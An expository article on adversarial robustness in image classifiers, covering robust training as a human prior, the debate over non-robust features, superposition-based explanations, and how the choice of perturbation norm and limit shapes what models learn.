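# Using robust training to steer models toward features people recognise, and the problem of giving learning a human prior

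## What robust training is and why it might favour features people recognise

Robust training fits a machine-learning model so that its answers stay correct under small changes to its inputs, including the most damaging changes possible within a fixed limit. Researchers developed it as a security measure, chiefly for image classifiers, which give a picture a label such as "dog" or "container ship". In 2019, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave it a second purpose in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They reasoned that a model that withstands changes people do not notice may come to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do.

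Ordinary training gives a classifier no reason to favour features people recognise. An algorithm goes through many labelled images and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model labels the images correctly as often as possible. Nothing in that procedure refers to ears, fur or wheels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that "a tail" is "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". A faint pixel texture that predicts cats as well as whiskers do is just as useful to the classifier.

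### Features, representations and adversarial examples

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that takes an input and returns a number. For example, one feature might measure how furry an image looks, and another the strength of a pattern too faint for people to see. Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and scale the feature f so that its average over the data is 0. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means that f tends to be positive for the +1 class and negative for the −1 class. It is robust if that average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the small change to each image that lowers y·f(x) the most. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust, because small changes can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label. Since usefulness is defined by an average, a useful feature can still indicate the wrong label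 for a particular image.

A neural network computes its features in layers. Its representation of an input is usually the vector of activations in the second-to-last layer, and the final step is little more than a weighted sum of those numbers. In ResNet-50, which Engstrom and colleagues used, a photograph of about 150,000 pixel values becomes 2,048 numbers. Ideally, two pictures with nearly the same representation would look alike. But in ordinarily trained networks, Engstrom and colleagues could easily make one picture's representation match that of an entirely different picture while leaving its appearance almost unchanged.

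An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer and found a hardly visible one for every image they tried. In one set of pictures that the network had classified correctly, it labelled all the altered versions "ostrich". Random noise has a much weaker effect. A network still classified about half of the handwritten digits correctly when noise had made them hardly readable, while adversarial changes less than a tenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Networks trained on separate data also misclassified many of the altered images, which suggests that the errors are not an accident of a single training run.

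To train against such changes, a developer first chooses a perturbation set, written Δ, which contains the changes the model must withstand, usually all those up to a size ε (epsilon). A norm is a rule for measuring that size. If a change raises one pixel value by 3, lowers another by 4 and leaves the rest alone, its l2 norm (the Euclidean length) is 5, and its l-infinity norm (the largest change to any single value) is 4. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, give 4/255 as a common l-infinity limit for images. This limit allows every pixel value to change at once, each by at most 4 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

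### The two training objectives

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, and let L be the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Standard training looks for

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

where E is the average over inputs x and their labels y. In words: choose the parameters that make the loss on the images, as they are, smallest on average.

Robust training puts a second optimisation inside the average. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it looks for

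min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change δ that raises the loss most for each image. The outer minimum is the training, which finds the parameters that keep the average loss low under that attack. If the only change in Δ is to leave the image as it is, the two objectives are the same.

Adversarial training, the usual method, alternates between the two parts. It searches for a damaging change to each training image, usually in repeated small steps, then updates the parameters on the altered image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had already trained networks on adversarial examples from a fast, simple attack. Mądry and colleagues added an explicit goal that did not depend on any one attack. When the loss is small for every change in Δ, no attack within Δ can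 succeed.

A toy problem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows why changing the training objective changes which features a model uses. Each input consists of one strong number and many weak ones. The strong number equals the label, +1 or −1, 95% of the time. Suppose there are 10,000 weak numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred 0.04 from zero on the label's side. The sign of any one weak number matches the label only about 52% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of just 0.01, so its sign matches the label well over 99% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore use the average.

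If an adversary can move every number by up to 0.08, it can shift the weak numbers so that their average is centred 0.04 on the wrong side of zero. A classifier that relies on that average is then right less than 1% of the time. The strong number changes little relative to its size. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a simple linear classifier on data of this kind, minimising the robust loss yields a model that is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. This model loses a few points of accuracy when there is no attack, but it no longer depends on the weak numbers.

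The strong number in this problem survives because it is large compared with ε, whether or not anyone finds it meaningful. Getting from "large compared with ε" to "recognisable" requires an assumption about human perception, which the 2019 work calls a prior.

### What a prior does in learning

Many functions can fit the same finite set of training images yet give different outputs on other images. A prior, or inductive bias, is whatever leads a learning method to choose some of these functions over others. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes hard biases, which rule functions out, from soft ones, which only make them less preferred. When fitting a curve to points, for example, a hard bias might allow only straight lines, while a soft bias might allow powers of x up to the fifteenth but penalise higher powers more. With the soft bias, the method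 still fits a straight line to points that lie on one, but it can also fit a curve when they don't.

Convolution is the best-known prior in computer vision, and Engstrom and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their proposal. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image, so when an object moves, the layer's response moves with it. This builds in the designer's belief that a cat on the left of a picture is the same kind of thing as a cat on the right. The textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* describes measuring how much this belief contributes by scrambling the pixels of the images and training again. A network without convolution does as well as before because it never depended on which pixels were neighbours, so any drop in the convolutional network's performance comes from its spatial prior.

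Even this prior works less reliably than its design suggests. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) reports tests of a wide variety of convolutional networks on objects in positions absent from their training. Only DenseNet-121 handled the new positions because of its architecture, although all the networks could learn to do so, for instance through earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Wilson adds that vision transformers, which lack the convolutional constraint, can respond more consistently to shifts after training than convolutional networks do. The designer's intention is therefore poor evidence of what a trained network does, and the same caution applies to priors introduced through the training objective.

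Robust training is a prior of that sort. It doesn't change the architecture, so the network can still compute every function it could before. In Wilson's terms, the bias is soft, because functions whose output changes within Δ incur a higher loss and training steers away from them.

### The 2019 proposal

Engstrom and colleagues argue that people give a picture the same label before and after a tiny change to its pixels, and that a model with a low robust loss does too. Because the model shares this invariance with people, it is "encouraged to use similar features". Tsipras and colleagues had made much the same point a year earlier, as an unexpected benefit of robustness. Engstrom and colleagues turned it into a method in which a designer uses Δ to express a belief about perception, and training carries that belief into the model's features.

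Robust training encourages a model to use features people recognise but does not ensure it, because a shared invariance limits which features the model can use without determining which ones it does use. A classifier that answers "cow" whenever the background is green would pass any test with changes of 4/255 without recognising cows. The set Δ also covers only a tiny neighbourhood of each picture, whereas people see the same animal across changes of light, pose and distance. Engstrom and colleagues report experiments in which the effects on a network's representation reach far beyond ε, even to images of classes absent from its training, but the training objective does not guarantee this.

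Ilyas and colleagues describe the prior more exactly in a case simple enough to solve. Two classes form bell-shaped clouds of points, and the classifier has to learn where each cloud is centred and how widely it spreads in each direction. Robust training with the l2 norm leaves the learned centres unchanged but blends the learned spread with that of a perfectly round cloud, more strongly as ε grows. This makes the classifier less sensitive in directions where a short step would otherwise have changed its answer a great deal. On this account, robust training encodes a preference for features that agree with a chosen norm. That preference is a human prior only to the extent that small distances in the norm match what people see as similar. Mądry and colleagues chose their set of changes to capture perceptual similarity, and left fuller notions of it to future research.

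### Three claims behind one conclusion

Ilyas and colleagues concluded from their experiments that robust and interpretable models will require "explicitly encoding human priors into the training process". As long as a model relies on patterns that people cannot see, any explanation that people can follow must leave out part of what the model used. Tidying up the explanation afterwards only hides the omission, so the problem has to be fixed during training.

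Taken together with the proposal to use robust training for the purpose, this conclusion contains three claims:

1. Models use features that people cannot see.
2. Robust training removes those features.
3. The features that remain are meaningful to people.

If models use features that people can't see, training for accuracy alone will not produce an interpretable model. Robust training would solve this only if it removes those features and the features that remain mean something to people. Either condition could fail even if models do use such features.

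There is good evidence that models use such features. Ilyas and colleagues relabelled slightly altered images so that only invisible patterns matched the labels, and networks trained on them still did well on ordinary test images. Mouton and colleagues repeated the experiment on five kinds of medical image, and on one set of tissue images the resulting model reached 59% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Some adversarial examples may have other causes, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of model weights "adversarial bugs".

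The invisible patterns do not always help. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared a standard and a robust ResNet-50 on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet pictures. Only the standard model was right on 10.0% of them, and only the robust model was right on 4.3%. With fine detail filtered out, the standard model correctly classified about a third of the pictures that only the robust model had got right. Fine patterns thus account for some of these errors, though any two models will disagree on some pictures.

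Results from even strong robust models suggest that robust training reduces a model's reliance on brittle patterns but does not eliminate it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four high-performing robust ImageNet classifiers under l-infinity changes of up to 4/255, the limit used in their training. The weakest fell from 71.0% accuracy on unaltered images to 42.2% under attack, and the strongest from 79.7% to 62.3%. These models did far better than the ordinarily trained medical classifiers of Mouton and colleagues, whose accuracy under attack was practically zero. Still, changes of the kind used in training turned right answers into wrong ones on roughly 17% to 29% of images. Robust training also does not penalise brittle patterns that only changes outside Δ would disturb.

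The claim about meaning is the most open to challenge. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of those four classifiers gave confident but different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time, while the classifiers' predictions were right between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The classifiers' low scores are partly a result of the design. The two models in a pair always disagree, so exactly one of them matches whatever a person chooses, and the four together must average about 50%. The scores do show that none of the four matched people's choices noticeably better than the others. Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to make the images, provide a fairer measure. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one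 another 81.3% of the time.

Other findings favour the proposal. Reznik and colleagues cite experiments in which images optimised on robust networks changed how people classified them, and others in which such images influenced activity in monkeys' visual cortex. But they point out that a partial overlap between the model's features and the brain's would be enough to produce these effects.

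## Finding out whether a model relies on features people cannot see

High accuracy does not show which features a model uses, since a faint texture and a pair of ears can both lead to the right answer. Ilyas and colleagues therefore altered a set of training images so that only one kind of feature still matched the labels, trained a new network on them, and measured its accuracy on ordinary images. If the network does well, it must have learned patterns that help to classify ordinary images.

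### The formal definitions

Ilyas and colleagues make the terms "useful" and "robust" exact by scaling every feature to variance 1 and setting a threshold for each measure. A feature f is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

E[ min over δ in Δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

where Δ is the perturbation set. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ, even zero.

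The toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues shows how much the two measures can differ. The average of the 10,000 weak numbers has a usefulness of about 0.97, and the single strong number has a usefulness of 0.90. Once an adversary can move every number by 0.08, the usefulness of the average falls to about −0.97, while that of the strong number falls only to 0.82.

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) shows that for features that are weighted sums of pixel values, the second measure equals usefulness minus ε times the feature's sensitivity, the most it can change per unit of perturbation. He also found a gap in the definition. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a highly sensitive one that predicts nothing can count as useful and non-robust, even though its predictive part is robust. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) argues that the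 definition is vacuous because for every robust feature there is a non-robust function with the same values on all the real data, so every dataset has "non-robust features". Because of these gaps, the case that networks use non-robust but predictive patterns depends on the experiments.

### Removing the non-robust features

In the first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to strip non-robust features out of the training images. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and worked in four steps:

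1. Train a robust classifier adversarially, allowing changes with an l2 length of up to 0.5.
2. Take a training image x with label y, and pick a second training image at random, whatever its label.
3. Alter the second image in 1,000 small steps until the robust classifier's representation of it nearly matches its representation of x.
4. Give the altered image the label y, and do the same for every other training image.

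The second image was chosen at random, so whatever remains of it does not predict y. Only the features that the robust classifier computes predict y, provided that the matching changes no other features. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these "robustified" images in the ordinary way. As a control, they built another set by the same steps, using a standard classifier instead of the robust one.

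| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under attack, ε = 0.25 | Under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on the robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on the control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network trained on robustified images withstood many attacks, although its training did not penalise brittle features. Vulnerability therefore depends on the training data as well as the training method. Each control image tends to look like the random image it started from, so most of the labels would seem wrong to a person. A network trained on the control images still classified 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly.

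Later tests found that the robustness of such networks was limited. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used AutoAttack, a more reliable attack method than PGD, with l-infinity changes of up to 4/255. In one comparison, a network trained on robustified images kept only 12.37% accuracy. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, such a network fell to 2.0% at 8/255, while an adversarially trained one kept 61.6%. To look for the cause, the researchers robustified the images again, using the representation of the network trained on the first robustified set. The new images resembled their random starting images, much as the control images do. This suggests that the network was again relying on features people cannot see, even though its training images came from a robust model.

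### Leaving only the invisible patterns

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues did the reverse and arranged for only invisible patterns to match the labels:

1. Train a standard classifier.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that turns each class into the next one on the list.
3. Alter the image slightly until the classifier gives the target class as its answer.
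4. Label the altered image with the target class.

The third step uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly makes a small change to the pixels in the direction that most favours the target class and shrinks the total change whenever it exceeds the limit. The limit on CIFAR-10 was an l2 length of 0.5, too small for people to notice much difference. Under the fixed rule, a picture that still looks like a dog to people now has the label "frog". A new network trains only on these pictures and is then tested on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

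| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Chance is harder to estimate for Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine animal groups, because dogs make up 118 of its 203 original classes. The CIFAR-10 networks also did well on a separate test set that other researchers collected later, scoring 55% for random targets and 44% for fixed ones.

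### Why the fixed targets are the stronger test

With random targets, a picture's visible content is initially unrelated to its new label, but the attack can create a faint connection. In Nakkiran's example, pushing a dog picture towards "plane" might make it slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against a blue sky. A network could learn from that tint, which is a cue people recognise. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues published in the online journal *Distill* in August 2019, measured this effect. Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier and trained a new linear classifier on the random-target images using only those features. It reached 23.5% on the ordinary test images, so robust features can explain some of the 63.3%. Goh calls this a weak lower bound, since more complex robust features might leak more.

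Under the fixed rule, almost every picture labelled "frog" plainly shows a dog, so a network that learns from the dog's appearance will label real dogs as frogs. Any accuracy above chance must therefore come from the invisible patterns. When Goh repeated his test on the fixed-target images, the robust features gave 6.81% accuracy, which is worse than guessing. He concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the network's accuracy in this case.

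The fixed rule also deals with the mixtures Goh found in the definition. An attack would flip only the sensitive, useless part of such a mixture, and the predictive part would still point to the wrong label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that a network relying on such a mixture would fail on ordinary images.

Ilyas and colleagues scored the fixed-target network a second time by the shifted labels, counting "frog" as the right answer for a dog. It got 16.2%, against 43.7% by the true labels, so it had relied more on the invisible patterns than on the visible ones. When they used a robust classifier to make the altered images, the result reversed, with scores of 5.8% by the true labels and 65.5% by the shifted ones. A developer can run the same test on any image classifier with one extra training run. A high score by the true labels means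 the classifier responds to invisible patterns that a new network can learn and use.

Repeat experiments on CIFAR-10 found the same effect but did not reproduce its size. With fixed targets, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports 33.4%, and Nakkiran got 33.2% with l2 changes and 23.7% with l-infinity changes. All three scores are well above the 10% expected from guessing. In the l-infinity case, though, his network's predictions matched the shifted labels more often (40.4%) than the true ones, so networks do not always rely mostly on the invisible patterns.

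### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

The fixed-target test shows that some adversarial examples exploit predictive patterns, but others might exploit plain errors in one network. Nakkiran set out to make examples of the second kind. He attacked one network while requiring ten others, trained on the same task from different random starting weights, to keep giving the correct answer. In symbols, he searched for a small change to x that minimises

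L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x, y)

where f is the attacked network, t the target class, and f_i the ten others. The l-infinity version fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. A network that trained on these examples with fixed targets got 2.5% by the true labels and 75.9% by the shifted ones. It had learned nothing useful from the invisible changes.

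Nakkiran also built a problem whose data, he argues, contain no brittle patterns. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can solve this problem and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it had fitted the wrong labels too, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test image.

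In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues agreed that such bugs exist and said they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that fixing the bugs would still leave the vulnerability that comes from useful features. They added that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer between networks or teach a new network anything, which fits their view that attacks transfer because networks share useful features.

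How common each kind is depends on the size of the attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* trained four more copies of the attacked network from different starting weights and compared the copies' combined output before and after each attack. It scaled the difference so that 1 is typical of two ordinary images from the two classes and a score near 0 means the attack works only on the original network. Among successful attacks on a standard ResNet-50 with changes of up to 1/255, 64.3% scored below 0.10. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, so at the larger sizes nearly all successful attacks on this network change patterns that the copies also respond to.

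When the researchers flipped, cropped or slightly rotated the images, about 86% of the examples made by Nakkiran's method returned to the correct label, while 95% of the ordinary PGD examples kept the wrong one. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low when the network's weights change slightly, reduced the share of low-scoring attacks at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change needed to move the shared patterns stayed at an l2 length of 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

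### Patterns that help only some learners

Li and colleagues object to calling the invisible patterns useful, arguing that a feature that captures something real about an image should help with more than one learning task. They compared ordinary classification with three tasks that need no labels: matching two altered copies of one image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. For each task they trained one network on the original images, one on robustified images, and one on images that carry only a standard classifier's features. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy of the linear classifier for the network trained on original images.

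On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 0.791 of the original accuracy on every task, while the non-robust ones kept as little as 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, the non-robust features kept 0.645 for classification but only 0.074 for matching copies. Attacks transferred well between architectures trained to classify, but poorly between networks trained on different tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts particular to one learning task.

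This narrows the original claim without refuting it. A pattern that helps only classifiers can still determine what a classifier does, and a person trying to understand that classifier cannot see it. Engstrom and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2019 that a dataset can contain such patterns without every model learning them. The new finding is that the learning task strongly affects which patterns a network picks up, so the data alone do not determine which ones it learns.

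### Patterns that are pieces of visible things

A pattern that people cannot see can still be part of something they recognise. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguish accidental regularities of a dataset from small pieces of recognisable things, such as the texture of a dog's nose. A network could respond to that texture so strongly that a tiny change to it flips the network's answer. They describe such features as entangled with robust ones.

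Springer and colleagues tested whether robust and non-robust features are related. They trained classifiers on relabelled images, so that only non-robust features could help, and tested them on robustified images, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the classifiers would do no better than chance. On nine groups of ImageNet animals, where chance is about 11%, the fixed-target classifier scored between 21.8% and 24.4% on test sets made with robust models. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, it scored between 11.1% and 14.3%. Springer and colleagues treat these scores as a lower bound, because the visible features push this classifier towards wrong answers. The ImageNet result is fairly convincing, but the CIFAR-10 scores are only slightly above chance.

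An ordinarily trained network scored between 56.3% and 79.9% on the robustified CIFAR-10 images. Such networks therefore use many robust features as well as brittle ones.

### Interference inside the network

Another explanation places the weakness in the way a network stores its features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied small networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, and found evidence of a link to adversarial examples. In this line of work, a feature is a concept that the network represents as a direction in its activations. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so a third must overlap with at least one of the others. When the network reads off the strength of feature j, it gets

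a_j + Σ over i ≠ j of a_i·(v_i·v_j)

where a_i is the strength of feature i, v_i is its direction (scaled to length 1), and v_i·v_j is the overlap between two directions. The sum is interference. It stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, and the attacker raises each of them by only 0.1, the interference adds up to 1. The network then reads feature j as strongly present although nothing in the input corresponds to it.

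Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to attack in both directions. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The researchers varied how often each feature occurs, because a network can pack rare features more densely. Denser packing made the networks easier to attack, except that vulnerability dipped where features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the packing. In one comparison, features interfered with each other about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

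Gorton and Lewis had only indirect measures of superposition in a real network, ResNet-18. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. PGD attacks also increased the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351.

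These results may have another explanation, in which networks that store more features are easier to attack because they give the attacker more predictive patterns to exploit, and the dense packing is only a side effect. If adversarial training makes a network discard non-robust features, the network has fewer features to store and less need to overlap them, so the account of Ilyas and colleagues would also predict the ResNet-18 result. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, and so could not measure how much it contributes to vulnerability. Their measure of packing in the toy network also does not carry over to ordinary classifiers, because it depends on the size of the weights, and rescaling the weights can change the measure without changing any of the classifier's answers.

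*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) reports a more controlled test. Each input in its toy task lists amounts of evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total, so the researchers can check that an attack has changed the network's answer without changing the correct one. They derived the most effective attack from the network's geometry. This attack changes each amount in proportion to the overlap between its direction in the network and the difference between the two class directions. The attacks that PGD found pointed in almost the same direction as the derived attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction. Random changes scored about 0.

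Attack transfer between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as their feature directions became more alike. An attack can therefore transfer because two networks have the same interference, even if the attack exploits no predictive pattern in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* treats whatever the copies share as a feature of the data, and this result weakens that step.

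The fixed-target experiment is harder to explain by interference alone, because the new network learns to classify unaltered images. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the attacks encode interfering combinations of useful circuits, but they do not test this. Stevinson and colleagues make the more modest claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it, and they present their account as an addition to the earlier explanations.

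### What each account implies for the remedy

The remedy for bugs of the kind Nakkiran describes is better engineering. Limiting overfitting and using sharpness-aware training both reduce them, and neither requires any assumption about human perception. Li and colleagues suggest adversarial training on several learning tasks at once, since a shortcut that works for one task tends to fail on the others.

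Predictive patterns in the data need a different remedy, and they are the reason Ilyas and colleagues called for human priors. Robustness to small pixel changes captures only part of such a prior, as Hendrycks and Gilmer argued in the *Distill* exchange. Brittle patterns are also entangled with things people recognise, so a prior that suppressed every brittle pattern would suppress parts of those things too. Springer and colleagues found that a standard network did best on robustified images when the robust model used to make them had been trained against very small changes, with an l2 length of 1/32. A mild prior may therefore keep more of the features that different networks share.

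If attacks succeed because stored features interfere with one another, a network with more dimensions or fewer features should be less vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis expect a trade-off, because superposition lets a network do the work of a much larger one. But extra capacity would not make brittle patterns less predictive. In the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, a linear classifier that relies on the weak numbers fails under attack even though it has no such interference. Similarly, a large enough network could store a faint texture and a pair of ears without overlap and still rely on the texture.

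## Choosing the changes a model must ignore

A designer chooses the perturbation set Δ based on a belief about which changes people notice, and that belief can be wrong in two ways. If Δ omits changes that people don't notice, the model can still use patterns they don't see. Including changes that people do notice trains the model to ignore something they see.

### How the set shapes what a model learns

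The effect of Δ is easiest to calculate for the two bell-shaped clouds of Ilyas and colleagues, which have the same shape and are centred at μ and −μ. The classifier gives each new point the label whose cloud makes it more probable. When the features vary independently, it does this with a weighted sum of the features, where each weight is the feature's mean divided by its variance. A feature with a small mean can therefore get a large weight if it varies very little.

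The estimated spread also implies a way of measuring distance, in which a step counts for more along a feature that varies little. A step of 0.1 is a full standard deviation for a feature with variance 0.01, but only a tenth of one for a feature with variance 1. The l2 norm, which limits the adversary, treats both steps alike. The first theorem of Ilyas and colleagues traces vulnerability to this mismatch. It considers an adversary who pays a penalty for the size of each change, at a rate C that exceeds 1/s for every variance s. Attacking the ordinarily trained model then raises its loss by

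Σ over variances s of [ (C·s / (C·s − 1))² − 1 ]

For a given total variance, the increase is smallest when all the variances are equal, because the cloud is then round and the data's distance agrees with the l2 norm. With C = 200, variances of 1 and 0.01 give an increase of 3.01, whereas two variances of 0.505 give 0.04.

The second theorem describes how robust training reduces the mismatch. The learned means stay the same, but each variance s becomes

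s/2 + 1/L + √(s/L + s²/4)

where L (the theorem's λ) shrinks as the attack limit ε grows. With a very large L, the formula returns s itself. As L shrinks, the term 1/L, which is the same for every feature, comes to dominate, and the learned cloud becomes rounder. In matrix terms, training blends the covariance of the data with the identity matrix.

In this example, the two features have means of ±(1, 0.3) and variances of 1 and 0.01. The attack may move each point by an l2 distance of up to 0.5. The table shows how the classifier changes as the blend gets stronger.

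| Training | Weights of the two features | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Angle to the line between centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 to 30 | 99.9% | 6% | 71° |
| Robust, L = 10 | 1 to 2.6 | 96% | 65% | 52° |
| Robust, L = 1 | 1 to 0.7 | 89% | 73% | 19° |

The standard classifier relies almost entirely on the second feature, which an attacker can push to the wrong side of zero with a step of little more than 0.3. At L = 10, the formula raises the second feature's variance from 0.01 to 0.137 but the first feature's only from 1 to 1.19, which removes most of the second feature's advantage. The theorem covers only small attack limits. The L = 1 row only illustrates the trend, because its typical attack length of about 1.1 is more than the distance from a class centre to the midpoint between the classes. A stronger prior can also reduce accuracy. If the learned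 cloud were perfectly round, the weights would be 1 to 0.3, and accuracy would fall to about 86% without the attack and 71% with it.

The last column concerns the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest. A third theorem shows that robust training can reduce the largest possible angle between the gradient and the line joining the two centres. Following the robust classifier's gradient therefore moves a typical member of one class closer to a typical member of the other.

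### The norm and its limit

Changing the norm changes the prior. In the same example, the l-infinity norm sets a cut-off below which a feature is ignored, while the l2 norm reduces a feature's weight gradually. If the adversary has an l-infinity limit of 0.5, it can move both features by 0.5 at once. The second feature's mean is only 0.3, so the attack makes it misleading on average. The best linear classifier under this attack ignores that feature, and its accuracy is 84% without the attack and 69% with it. An l2 adversary has to divide its budget between the features, and the best linear classifier under that attack still gives the second feature about 0.7 times the weight of the first.

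For pictures, the l2 and l-infinity limits each allow some changes that the other forbids. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. An l2 limit of 1 allows an attacker to change one value from zero to full brightness, or to change every value by about 4.6/255. An l-infinity limit of 8/255 forbids the first change but allows every value to change by up to 8/255, nearly twice the 4.6/255 that the l2 limit allows.

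*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) compared the two norms on 100 classes of ImageNet, with changes limited to sizes that people found about equally noticeable. A network trained against l-infinity changes kept 55.7% accuracy under l-infinity attack but only 3.7% under l2 attack. One trained against l2 changes kept 46.1% under l-infinity attack and 41.0% under l2 attack. It was also more accurate under attacks that distort images through JPEG compression (56.6%, compared with 10.8% for the l-infinity network), but less accurate on unaltered images (75.3%, compared with 81.7%). The l2 set was the broader prior in this comparison, although the experiment measured resistance to attack, not whether people could recognise the features.

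The choice of ε is harder, because the same amount of pixel change can be harmless in one direction and change the picture's class in another. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows a picture of a rose hip with added noise, motion blur or altered colour saturation. Each version differs from the original by an l-infinity distance of 240/255, close to the maximum, and still plainly shows a rose hip. Another change of the same size turns the picture into one of a different class.

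Much smaller changes can also alter what people see if someone designs them to. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) collects several cases from earlier work. An l-infinity change of 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, while random noise of that size is meaningless to people. On CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people, and changes of 32/255 can move a picture towards another class. Some defences still aimed for robustness at 32/255. Bartoldson and colleagues later found that even attacks within the usual CIFAR-10 limit produced some images that people could no longer classify correctly.

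### When a model ignores what people see

A robust model can therefore fail by responding too little to changes in a picture. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, argued that training a model to resist norm-bounded perturbations can cause such failures. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the reverse of an ordinary one, the picture changes enough that people give it a new label, but the model keeps the old one.

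For an image x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that leads people to give it a different label. If the training limit ε is larger than ε*(x), a model that keeps the same label under every change in Δ must mislabel either x or a changed version of it. If ε is smaller, the model's label may still change under larger changes that people consider harmless. When some harmless changes have a larger norm than some meaningful ones, no value of ε avoids both errors.

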